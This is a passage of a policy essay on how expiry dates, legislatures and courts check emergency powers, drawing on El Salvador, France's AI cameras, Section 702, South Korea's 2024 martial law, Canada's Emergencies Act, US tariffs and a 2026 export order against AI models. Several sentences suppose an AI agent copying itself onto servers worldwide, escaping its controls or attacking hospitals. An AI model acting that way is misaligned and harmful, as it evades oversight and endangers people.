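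Differences between legislatures make very long emergencies more common than the formula predicts. If half of all legislatures were sceptical and renewed with probability 0.5, while the other half were compliant and renewed with probability 0.98, the average chance of a first renewal would be 0.74. With that average, the formula would give an expected life of about 115 days. But orders would last 60 days on average in the sceptical legislatures and 1,500 in the compliant ones, so the true average would be 780 days.

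### El Salvador's 30-day emergency

El Salvador has come close to the compliant extreme. In March 2022, after gangs killed 62 people in one day, the Legislative Assembly suspended several constitutional rights at President Nayib Bukele's request. According to AP (2026), police can now hold people for 15 days without a hearing, up from 72 hours, and intercept communications without a court order.

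The constitution limits such a suspension to 30 days but allows repeated extensions while the original circumstances last, as Infobae's *La Asamblea Legislativa extiende el régimen de excepción por otros 30 días* (2026) explains. If the Assembly does not vote for another extension, the rights return automatically.

El Salvador's Assembly has approved every extension of the state of exception. Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed the 57th on 24 November 2026, by 57 votes to one with two members absent, after the leader of Bukele's party in the Assembly asked it to skip the usual procedure. If each extension had independently had a 90% chance of passing, the chance of all 57 passing would have been about 1 in 400.

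El Salvador's government first justified the emergency by the high number of murders and now also cites the low number. The March 2026 decree said an extension was needed to sustain the gains in security and prevent a resurgence of violence, according to Infobae's *El Salvador suma una nueva extensión de régimen de excepción* (2026). The government could presumably have used a rise in murders to justify an extension too.

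A renewal vote shows what the majority wants, but the people who most need protection from misuse are usually in the minority. Bukele's supporters can fairly say that voters want the renewals, since a poll cited in the March debate found 95 per cent support for his security policies. But the government has detained more than 93,000 people, and Bukele has said that 8,000 innocent people were released. Amnesty International counted at least 470 deaths in custody by July 2026 and says that the authorities have treated critics as criminals, according to Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026).

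### France's AI cameras

France's trial of AI video surveillance had an end date and an evaluation, which should have made renewal harder. Parliament authorised the trial in May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics. The software scans camera footage for predefined events, such as an abandoned bag or a sudden crowd movement, and alerts a human operator.

The trial should have ended in March 2025, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. Parliament first extended it to the end of 2027. In August 2026 it passed a law extending the trial again to the end of 2030, partly to cover the Winter Olympics in the Alps, so a trial planned for less than two years will now last more than seven.

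Parliament also expanded where the software can be used, which was originally only at sporting, recreational and cultural events and on the transport serving them. It can now also be used at buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, and the interior minister decides which ones. Each authorisation lasts up to three months, but officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net argues in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that this could make the surveillance almost permanent.

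The evaluation did little to stop any of this. The committee that assessed the trial criticised the software's performance, and Senator Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie told the interior minister that it failed to detect crowd movements or people carrying weapons. The Paris police chief, Patrice Faure, conceded "mixed results" at the Olympics but argued that the software needed more data to improve, according to Public Sénat's *« L'IA, j'y crois beaucoup »*. He wanted more time partly because the cameras didn't yet work well, whereas El Salvador's government had wanted it because its policy had worked. Parliament could have avoided this by stating in 2023 which results would end the trial.

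Other limits have held better than the end date. Faure would like to use the software at protests, but the law still doesn't allow it. Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026) found no sign that police had used it at the demonstrations of 17 October. The law also still bars the software from recognising faces.

### When the president renews his own powers

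In the United States, the president can renew a national emergency without a vote. According to Little, a Senate committee found in 1973 that four outdated emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which the powers that rested on those emergencies lapsed two years later.

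The Act set up two checks on new emergencies, and both have worked badly. One ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it, but he can do so by publishing a notice and informing Congress. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports 48 active emergencies in March 2026, up from 34 in late 2019. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest, over Iran, in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it annually.

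The other check is a review by Congress every six months. The Act says that each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Both houses have taken this to mean that members may force a vote but don't have to hold one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023). For most emergencies, no member has forced one.

A 1983 Supreme Court decision weakened the review further. The 1976 Act had let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha*, the court ruled that Congress could not use such resolutions to overturn executive decisions. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress fell short of the two-thirds majority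 needed to override him.

Even a missed renewal deadline may have no practical effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* notes that one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. The government renewed it anyway, and it is still in force. An expiry date works only if somebody, such as a company willing to sue, insists that the power has ended.

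A president can also keep an expiring power in force by declaring an emergency. President George W. Bush did this in August 2001, when the statute behind American export controls was about to expire. Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018, so the rules stayed in force for 17 years without the statute Congress had let expire. In 2026 Lutnick used a later version of those rules against Anthropic, and Fable 5 went offline as a result.

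### The Patriot Act and Section 702

When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept an expiry date on the other two, including Section 215, and extended them several times, once for four years under Barack Obama. In March 2020 the House and Senate could not agree on another extension, and both provisions expired. Congress has not revived them, though the FBI could keep using them in investigations that had already begun. The expiry date did end Section 215's wider powers, but only after 18 years.

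Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows more clearly what a deadline can achieve. It lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The agencies also collect messages between those foreigners and Americans, and the FBI can search for an American's messages without a warrant. Congress passed the law in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, a proposal to require a warrant for the FBI's searches for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 vote, according to the privacy software company Proton.

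The deadline still gave critics some leverage. In the 2024 renewal, Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searches into law. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI had begun tightening its rules before the vote, so the deadline accounts for only part of the drop.

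The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Trump wanted an 18-month renewal without changes, but 20 House Republicans blocked it, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026). Congress postponed the decision with a 10-day extension and then a 45-day one. Grayer reported for CNN in *FISA* (2026) that some Democrats who had supported the programme worried about renewing it under an administration they didn't trust.

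Then Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no known national security experience, and as head of the federal housing finance agency he had helped launch doubtful mortgage-fraud investigations of Trump's perceived adversaries, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Nearly all House Democrats and 19 Republicans voted against another short extension, which failed 198 to 218. The law expired on 12 June.

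The expiry date let members reconsider the power once they knew who would oversee it. This is the best argument for a sunset clause, because a legislature can't predict in 2024 whom a president will appoint in 2026. A permanent law would have given Pulte the same powers as a director both parties trusted.

But the surveillance continued. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law keeps an approval valid for the full year even if Section 702 expires first. The court had issued one in March, so the agencies can keep collecting messages until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence after the dispute over Pulte, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially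 reduced collection, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports.

This grace period prevents a political dispute from suddenly cutting off intelligence about a real attack. It also gives the programme's supporters nine months to seek a vote they are more likely to win. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the new members are likely to demand a warrant requirement. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who supports the programme, has urged Congress to renew it before they take office.

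*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some supporters of the surveillance power want to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Members would then have to reject the whole bill to end the power. Congress could prevent this with a rule requiring a separate vote on any renewal, but a later Congress could waive the rule.

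### Making renewal harder

A legislature can make renewal harder by requiring its own approval. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a 2019 bill, would have ended a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it (FAS 2019). This avoids the *Chadha* problem, because a president who needs Congress's approval gains nothing by vetoing it.

When an emergency expires also depends on how the law counts days. A 2025 reform bill published by govinfo would end an emergency after 20 days on which the House and Senate are in session, unless Congress approves it. The House usually spends most of October in an election year away from Washington, so an emergency declared at the start of that month could last past the election without a vote. If the limit were 20 calendar days, the emergency would end before the election unless Congress approved it.

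Requiring fresh evidence is meant to stop officials from resubmitting last month's reasons, but it helps less if a friendly majority judges the evidence. El Salvador's ministers already give the Assembly new evidence, such as recent arrests and drug seizures, and the Assembly always accepts it. An independent technical body could report whether an AI system still poses the danger that led to the order, even if legislators ignored its findings.

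In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed making each renewal harder than the last. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the vote, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which extensions after the first need 60 per cent.

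Ackerman's rule would require the president to win over some of his opponents, who are the people most likely to suffer from misuse. In the United States Senate, 21 of the 100 members could eventually end an emergency. But the rule depends on the opposition holding a reasonable number of seats. Bukele's request in November won 57 of 60 votes, or 95 per cent, so it would have passed even at Ackerman's highest threshold. A small opposition could also use its veto to demand something unrelated in exchange for renewing a restriction that everybody agrees is necessary.

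None of these rules covers the data officials keep after a power expires. If the Department of Homeland Security orders an AI company to identify the accounts behind an attack, the department may still have a list of activists when the order ends. Australia's COVIDSafe law required officials to delete the app's data once the health minister decided the app was no longer needed. An AI law could require officials to delete data collected under an expired order, except evidence that a court needs. An inspector would have to check for copies, because officials can easily claim to have deleted a file they kept.

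### Time limits for AI orders

Two proposals would put time limits on emergency powers over AI. One, written for the Cato Institute, would end a governor's emergency declaration unless the state legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The other, by an author at the Atlantic Council, would end a federal order against a widely used AI model after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. It does not specify who would judge the evidence, so the official who signed the order might also get to renew it.

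The Fable 5 restrictions lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, so a 30-day limit would never have taken effect. If the Cato author's rule had applied to the federal government, Congress would have had to vote by 26 June, and Lutnick would have had to defend the order in public. The rule might also have encouraged him to settle with Anthropic sooner.

The Cato author answers the objection that emergencies require speed by pointing out that a governor could still act in the first hours. A harder problem is that a short limit may end a restriction that is still needed. An AI agent that has copied itself onto servers around the world doesn't become safe because a 30-day limit has expired. The legislature may be in recess or, as with Section 702, refuse to renew the power because it distrusts an appointee.

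Frequent renewal votes can also end a restriction that is still needed. Suppose a danger lasts 360 days and the legislature wrongly refuses 5 per cent of renewals. With 30-day limits, the restriction must be renewed 11 times, and its chance of lasting long enough is 0.95¹¹, or about 57 per cent. With 90-day limits, it must be renewed only three times, and the chance rises to about 86 per cent.

Setting different time limits for different orders would reduce this conflict. An order to suspend a campaign's account could expire after a few days unless a judge extended it, because such an order is easy to misuse and one account is rarely the whole danger. An order to shut down a model that is attacking hospitals could last 90 days. If the legislature failed to vote, the government could still ask a court to continue that order, just as it could still seek individual surveillance orders if Section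 702 lapsed. The law would also have to ban new orders based on the same facts, because otherwise a Secretary could replace an expired order with an identical one the next day.

Unlike most safeguards, an expiry date can end a power even if nobody has discovered its misuse. But legislators who don't know about the misuse may vote to renew the power, as many members of Congress did with Section 215 of the Patriot Act while the government's interpretation of the word "relevant" in it was secret.

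Whether an expiry date can end emergency powers against a leader's will depends on who can renew them. A president who needs a vote in Congress may be refused, but one who can renew by giving notice needs no one else's approval. A leader can also get around the expiry date by controlling the legislature, as Hitler did by the time the Reichstag extended the Enabling Act, or by switching to another power.

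Expiry dates are least effective at undoing harm. The National Emergencies Act expressly leaves in place actions completed before an emergency ends. If a Secretary had suspended a campaign's AI account on 5 October 2026 under a 30-day order, the campaign would have got it back on 4 November, the day after the election.

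## Legislatures and courts that stop misuse

A legislature or court can stop a misuse of emergency powers before those powers expire, provided that its members find out in time and officials obey them. South Korea's National Assembly stopped martial law in one night in December 2024, three months after the incoming defence minister had denied any plan to impose it.

### The denial

In the summer of 2024, South Korea's opposition Democratic Party began warning that President Yoon Suk Yeol was preparing to declare martial law. Yoon's nominee for defence minister, the retired general Kim Yong-hyun, rejected the claim at his confirmation hearing on 2 September (The Korea Times, 2024). He said he doubted that the public would tolerate martial law or that the army would obey it, and that he wouldn't obey it himself. The next day, Daum's *Democratic Party fans claims Yoon is planning martial rule*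 (2024) described the opposition's warnings as "unsupported".

The hearing was largely a formality, because a South Korean president can appoint ministers other than the prime minister without the Assembly's approval, as the Stimson Center explained. Later that month, Democratic members introduced bills to require the Assembly's consent to martial law in peacetime, but the bills hadn't passed by December.

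Kim later told the Constitutional Court that he had recommended martial law to Yoon, according to The Korea Times (2025). That doesn't prove he was lying in September, since he may have changed his mind. But Financial News (2026) reports that a special prosecutor alleges military counterintelligence officers screened generals with martial law in mind between March and September 2024. Even if Kim was sincere, he could not bind the president to his promise.

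### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon declared martial law on television shortly before 10.30 p.m. on 3 December, saying he had to root out "anti-state forces". A military decree banned all political activity from 11 p.m., including the Assembly's, and put the press under army control. South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so the decree forbade the one vote that could legally end martial law.

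Police closed the gates of the Assembly grounds, let members through for a while, then closed them again. Lee Jae-myung, the Democratic leader, livestreamed himself climbing the fence and asked citizens to come. The Assembly's 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed it too. Special forces landed by helicopter shortly before midnight and broke into the main building through the windows at about 12.30 a.m. Staff piled up furniture and used fire extinguishers to hold them off.

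At about 1 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave, but Yoon waited more than three hours before announcing that he would comply. Prosecutors say he told a commander during the night to keep going because he could declare martial law two or three more times. Yoon denies this. The episode lasted about six hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence*.

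### What the vote depended on

The constitution let the Assembly end martial law, but members had to get into the building to vote. They needed 151 of 300 votes and had 190, so the vote would have failed if police had kept out another 40 members. It also helped that Yoon's opponents had won the April election and held 192 seats. Eighteen members of his own party voted against him that night, but 18 votes would have achieved little in an Assembly his party controlled.

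Soldiers and police obeyed slowly. Officers who controlled the airspace over Seoul didn't know why the helicopters were coming and delayed them by about 40 minutes. A colonel told reinforcements to stop before crossing a bridge to the Assembly. The special forces commander testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out of the chamber. Yoon denied giving the order, and no soldier dragged any members out.

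Thousands of people surrounded the Assembly building, and some stood in front of military vehicles. Many were old enough to remember May 1980, when soldiers enforcing martial law killed about 200 people in Gwangju. The Constitutional Court later found that the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

A larger force might have succeeded. Kim testified that he had wanted to deploy more troops, some of them to the opposition party's headquarters and a left-wing polling firm, but that Yoon overruled him (Free Malaysia Today, *Yoon never intended martial law, says jailed ex-defence minister*, 2025). Kim had reason to say this because it supported Yoon's defence that he had only meant to warn the opposition.

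An order to suspend an AI account would meet much less of this resistance. A crowd can't physically block a change to a server setting, and the engineer who disables the account may see only a customer number and a legal notice, whereas soldiers at a broken window could see the people they were about to drag out.

### Removal and punishment

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party walked out. A second attempt succeeded a week later with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and suspended him from office.

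Vacancies on the Constitutional Court then put Yoon's removal at risk. Removing a president takes six votes, and only six of the court's nine seats were filled, so a single judge could have kept Yoon in office. The prime minister, as acting president, declined to appoint the Assembly's nominees. The Assembly impeached him as well, and his replacement appointed two of the nominees. All eight judges voted to remove Yoon on 4 April 2025, 122 days after the decree.

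The criminal courts have taken longer. On 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for offences that included bypassing the cabinet and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)). It was the first final judgment against him and came 583 days after the decree (The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*). In February, a lower court had sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty on appeal, and the ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026)).

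In another case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for declaring an emergency. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 and also gave Kim 23 years. Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to the rubbish-carrying balloons that North Korea had been sending south.

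These sentences greatly increase what a future South Korean president would lose by misusing emergency powers as Yoon did. But the prosecutions were much easier because Yoon had failed. A president who had taken control of the Assembly would have had a say in who investigated him.

### Canada's nine-day emergency

Canada's Emergencies Act has more safeguards than most such laws. Both houses of parliament must vote on a declaration, and the government must hold an inquiry afterwards. Justin Trudeau's government used the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, against truck drivers and others protesting against COVID-19 rules. They had occupied central Ottawa for more than two weeks and blocked several crossings to the United States. The government banned some public assemblies and told banks to freeze assets, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom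 Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). Banks froze about 280 accounts without needing a judge's approval.

The House of Commons approved the declaration by 185 votes to 151 on 21 February. Trudeau led a minority government but had the support of a smaller left-wing party. He ended the emergency two days later, before the Senate voted. He said the danger had passed, while critics suspected he feared losing. By then police had cleared the protesters out of Ottawa, so the vote came too late to affect most of what the government had done.

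The inquiry, led by the judge Paul Rouleau, questioned Trudeau and his ministers in public. It revealed that Canada's intelligence service had not found a threat to national security under the definition in its own statute, which the Emergencies Act also uses. The government replied that the cabinet could read the definition more broadly, but refused to publish the legal advice it relied on. Rouleau concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the high threshold for using the Act, as Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada* notes. But he did not find the evidence overwhelming and said that reasonable people could disagree.

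Two courts later ruled the declaration unlawful. Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court did so on 23 January 2024, almost two years after it was made. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed on 16 January 2026, finding no reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed. Under the Act, a national emergency must be a situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. Police had used ordinary law to reopen the busiest blocked border crossing, at Windsor, the day before Trudeau invoked the Act.

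Government lawyers complained that the judges had the benefit of hindsight. Mosley admitted this and wrote that he might have agreed with the ministers if he had been in their place. Neither court found that Trudeau had acted to silence his critics, so the case is better described as an unlawful use of emergency powers than as proven misuse.

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa’s Emergencies Act appeal*. The protesters got their accounts back in 2022 because the emergency ended, not because of a court ruling. The judges can still decide how the next government may read the Emergencies Act.

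### $166 billion in tariffs

American courts moved faster in a dispute over tariffs and could order a better remedy. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency "regulate" imports. No president had used it to impose tariffs until February 2025, when Trump put them on Chinese goods. He extended the tariffs to Canada and Mexico in March and to most other countries in April.

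The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs on 28 May 2025, less than four months after the first ones took effect. An appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, and the government kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine more months. On 20 February 2026, 381 days after the first tariffs took effect, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

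The trade court, not the Supreme Court, ordered the refunds (Braumiller Law Group, *CAPE Phase 3 Set For October 6 After Data-Validation Delay*, 2026). Importers had paid about $166 billion in tariffs. By August they had got back more than $100 billion, and some had passed part of it on to customers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs*. By 5 November the customs agency had certified refunds of $128.4 billion, or 77 per cent of the total, though some of that money had not yet reached the importers (*Zollrückerstattung*, 2026, on a German investors' website).

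Much of the remaining dispute is about importers who never sued. The government says it will pay importers who have their own court orders, but argues on appeal that judges cannot order refunds for everyone else. It relies on *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people outside the lawsuit. In October the trade court certified a class action that could cover the importers who haven't sued. *American importers are one step closer to receiving $166 billion* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes their lawyers' request for automatic refunds.

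The president kept taxing imports after losing the case. According to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation*, he imposed a 10 per cent worldwide tariff under a different statute, which limits such tariffs to 150 days. The trade court ruled against that tariff too, in May, but an appeals court let it continue until it expired in July. He then used a third statute to put new tariffs on 60 economies. Each time he switched statutes, challenging the tariffs required a new lawsuit.

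The judges in the tariff case only had to decide what the Act allowed, not whether Trump's emergencies were real or what he wanted from them. Mosley likewise compared the facts with a definition. Judges are usually more willing to rule that a statute doesn't cover an action than that a president acted in bad faith, which is a good reason to define a power over AI narrowly.

### Two courts that deferred

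In other emergencies, judges accepted the government's word. In February 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens, and held them in camps. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, stayed at home, and a court convicted him for it.

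The Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction in *Korematsu v. United States* in December 1944, by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Court could not reject the military's judgment that it had no quick way to separate disloyal people from loyal ones. Justice Robert Jackson, in dissent, conceded that judges could not easily assess a military order, but he thought they should still refuse to approve it, because approval would leave a principle lying about "like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

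The government had also misled the Court. The army claimed Japanese Americans had been signalling to enemy ships. Justice Department lawyers knew that the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had contradicted this, but did not tell the judges plainly. Researchers found documents showing this about forty years later, and a federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000.

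The Supreme Court did not repudiate the decision until 2018, when Chief Justice John Roberts called it "gravely wrong the day it was decided" in a ruling that upheld Trump's restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority was repeating the same mistake by accepting a national security explanation for a policy that had begun in prejudice.

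In *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*, decided in April 1976, India's Supreme Court closed the courts to people detained during Indira Gandhi's Emergency, though several High Courts had been willing to hear them. During the argument, Justice H. R. Khanna asked whether anyone could go to court if a police officer killed a man out of personal enmity. The attorney general replied that nobody could while the Emergency lasted. Four of the five judges still ruled for the government. One of them, Y. V. Chandrachud, expressed a "diamond-bright, diamond-hard hope" that such things would not happen, in effect relying on an assurance that nobody had given in writing.

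Khanna dissented. In January 1977 Gandhi's government passed him over for chief justice, although he was next in seniority, and he resigned. A 1978 constitutional amendment barred later governments from suspending enforcement of the right to life and personal liberty, even in an emergency. The Supreme Court overruled *ADM Jabalpur* in a 2017 privacy case.

Both courts had the legal authority to help the people in the camps and prisons but were unwilling to use it against a government that claimed to be protecting the country. Their apologies came too late for most of those people.

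### The argument for deference

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think judges should generally defer to the government in an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that security and liberty compete, so somebody must decide how much of one to give up for the other. The government has secret intelligence, experts and the ability to act within hours, and judges have much less of all three. A judge who blocks a measure usually can't tell whether she is saving an innocent person from detention or allowing an attack.

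Posner and Vermeule also answer the usual objections to judges deferring to the government in an emergency. They accept that frightened officials may overreact, but argue that the same news frightens judges too, and that fear can make people act when they ought to. They also argue that governments don't keep every power they acquire, since American civil liberties recovered after both world wars. They concede that deference sometimes lets a bad policy through, but doubt that judges can identify the bad policies while the danger lasts. *Korematsu* partly supports that doubt, because the judges in that case had a misleading record.

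That case also supports the opposite conclusion. The government had better information than the Court and used that advantage to win. Judicial deference makes such concealment safer, because officials who know judges won't ask for the evidence have less reason to fear that anyone will check it.

Stephen Holmes's *In Case of Emergency* (2009) attacked the assumption that rules slow people down when speed matters. Hospital emergency staff follow strict protocols, such as checking a patient's blood type before a transfusion, because people in a hurry make mistakes they don't notice. David Cole argued in *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003) that even late judgments are useful, since government lawyers read them when the next crisis comes. Canada's appeal may eventually have that effect.

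The disagreement is sharper over honest mistakes than over deliberate misuse. Posner and Vermeule assume that officials are mostly trying to reduce the danger, partly because voters will punish them if they don't. An official who suspends an opposition party's AI account is trying to influence those voters, not to reduce the danger, so his superior knowledge of the danger is no reason to trust him. A judge can also ask why the party's account was suspended without understanding how an AI system escaped its controls.

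Judges have a stronger reason to defer when the order is to shut down a whole model. Whether a system is copying itself onto other computers is a hard technical question, and a judge who gets it wrong could do enormous damage.

### AI orders that take effect before a judge sees them

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which the company received on 12 June 2026, gave no specific details of the security concern, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. The department therefore did not need anyone else's agreement before customers lost the models.

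One of those customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. The Californian company makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had used Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind in AI can't recover the lost time. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic did not join the case and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter, even though it was already suing the government over its supply-chain designation. A developer may have good commercial reasons not to sue, even when its customers need it to.

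The department lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order had been legal.

American courts normally dismiss a case as moot once there is nothing left for them to stop. The government can deliberately make a case moot. In May 2021, a federal judge in Texas held a hearing on whether to block export controls on computer files for 3D-printed guns. Before he could rule, the government told him that the case was moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). Judges can still hear a dispute that is likely to recur but always ends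 too quickly to litigate, though the person suing must usually show that it is likely to happen to them again. Canadian judges have more freedom to hear moot cases, and Mosley ruled on an emergency that had ended 23 months earlier.

A dissident whose account disappears faces a harder problem than Legion did, because he must show that he has standing, or the right to bring the case. This means proving that the government caused his loss and that a court can repair it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose social media posts had disappeared said that federal officials had pressed the platforms to take the posts down. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs couldn't trace particular removals to particular officials. The platforms had often enforced their own rules before the officials contacted them. An AI company could likewise say that a critic had violated its terms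 of service.

A well-documented threat is easier to challenge. A month before *Murthy*, the same court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to drop the group because it supported gun rights. The association could describe a meeting with an insurer and point to the regulator's published letters, evidence of a kind that a blogger would seldom have.

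The *AI Kill Switch Act* would make this worse by letting only the company seek review in the D.C. Circuit. Users might try to sue under general administrative law instead. But in *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal milk-price orders, because the statute gave that right to milk handlers and did not mention consumers. A court could read the AI bill the same way unless Congress adds a sentence letting affected users sue.

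### What a judge needs in order to pause an order

Even a user with standing needs help within days. To get a preliminary injunction, which suspends an order until a full trial, he must show that he will probably win, that he will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour him. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) and gave great weight to the Navy's view that it needed to train with sonar, despite the possible harm to whales. A Secretary of Homeland Security would ask for similar deference.

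How much respect she deserves should depend on the order. Suppose that pausing an honest order against a model that is attacking hospitals would do 100 units of harm, and that leaving a dishonest order in place would do 10. If *p* is the chance that the order is honest, pausing it is better only when

*10 × (1 − p) > 100 × p*

which is true when *p* is below about 9 per cent. For one campaign's account, pausing an honest order might do only 2 units of harm, because the company can keep watching the account and block anything dangerous. The judge should then pause the order unless she is at least 83 per cent sure that it is honest. The numbers are invented, but a judge who defers equally in both cases will get at least one of them badly wrong.

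The judge also needs evidence quickly. A statute could require the Secretary to give the court the order, the written reasons for it and the messages that led to it within 24 hours, in a closed hearing if necessary. Courts can rule quickly when they have to. In 1971 the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after a judge first stopped the New York Times from publishing the papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

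Legislators could avoid the standing problem by making the government start the case. American surveillance law does this in emergencies. The Attorney General can approve surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a judge within seven days. If an order to suspend an AI account worked the same way, a blogger with no lawyer and no idea why his account had vanished would still get a judge's review. The procedure wouldn't cover an official who telephoned the company instead of issuing an order.

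### The survival test for a legislature

South Korea's Assembly learned of the breach when the president announced it on live television. Members of Congress learned of the Fable 5 order because Anthropic announced it, but they might never hear about a letter concerning a single account.

The Assembly could also act without Yoon's consent, because the constitution required only a majority vote, not his signature. Congress has no such power over American emergencies. Adopting the Korean rule would help an opposition party more than another reporting requirement would, though it would take a constitutional amendment.

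A violator can try to disable a legislature by force. A former deputy intelligence chief testified that a general had read him a list of people to arrest on the night of 3 December, including Lee and Woo. Relying on party loyalty is less visible and works more often. A legislature can undo some harm quickly, as the Assembly did when it restored civilian rule before most Koreans woke up. Legislatures are slower to compensate individuals, and survivors of the American camps waited more than four decades for payment.

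### The survival test for a court

Judges learn of a breach only when somebody sues, and in *Korematsu* they didn't learn the truth even with the case before them. Officials may also destroy the evidence. Yoon was convicted of, among other things, ordering an army commander to delete records from secure phones.

Courts can act without the violator's consent more easily than legislatures can, because a president cannot veto a judgment. But courts still need other officials to carry out their orders. In January 2025, Yoon's guards used barricades to stop investigators who had a judge's warrant for his arrest, and the investigators did not detain him until 12 days later.

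Disabling a court usually takes longer than disabling an inspector, but leaders can weaken a court by leaving seats empty, as South Korea's acting president did, or by promoting the judges who agree with them, as Gandhi did. They can also withdraw an order just before a ruling and issue a similar order later.

How much harm a court can undo depends on what the victim lost. Importers can get their tariffs back with interest because the government knows what each one paid. Legion could not have recovered the days its engineers spent without Fable 5, and federal agencies are generally immune from claims for such damages.

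## Independent overseers, auditors and whistleblowers

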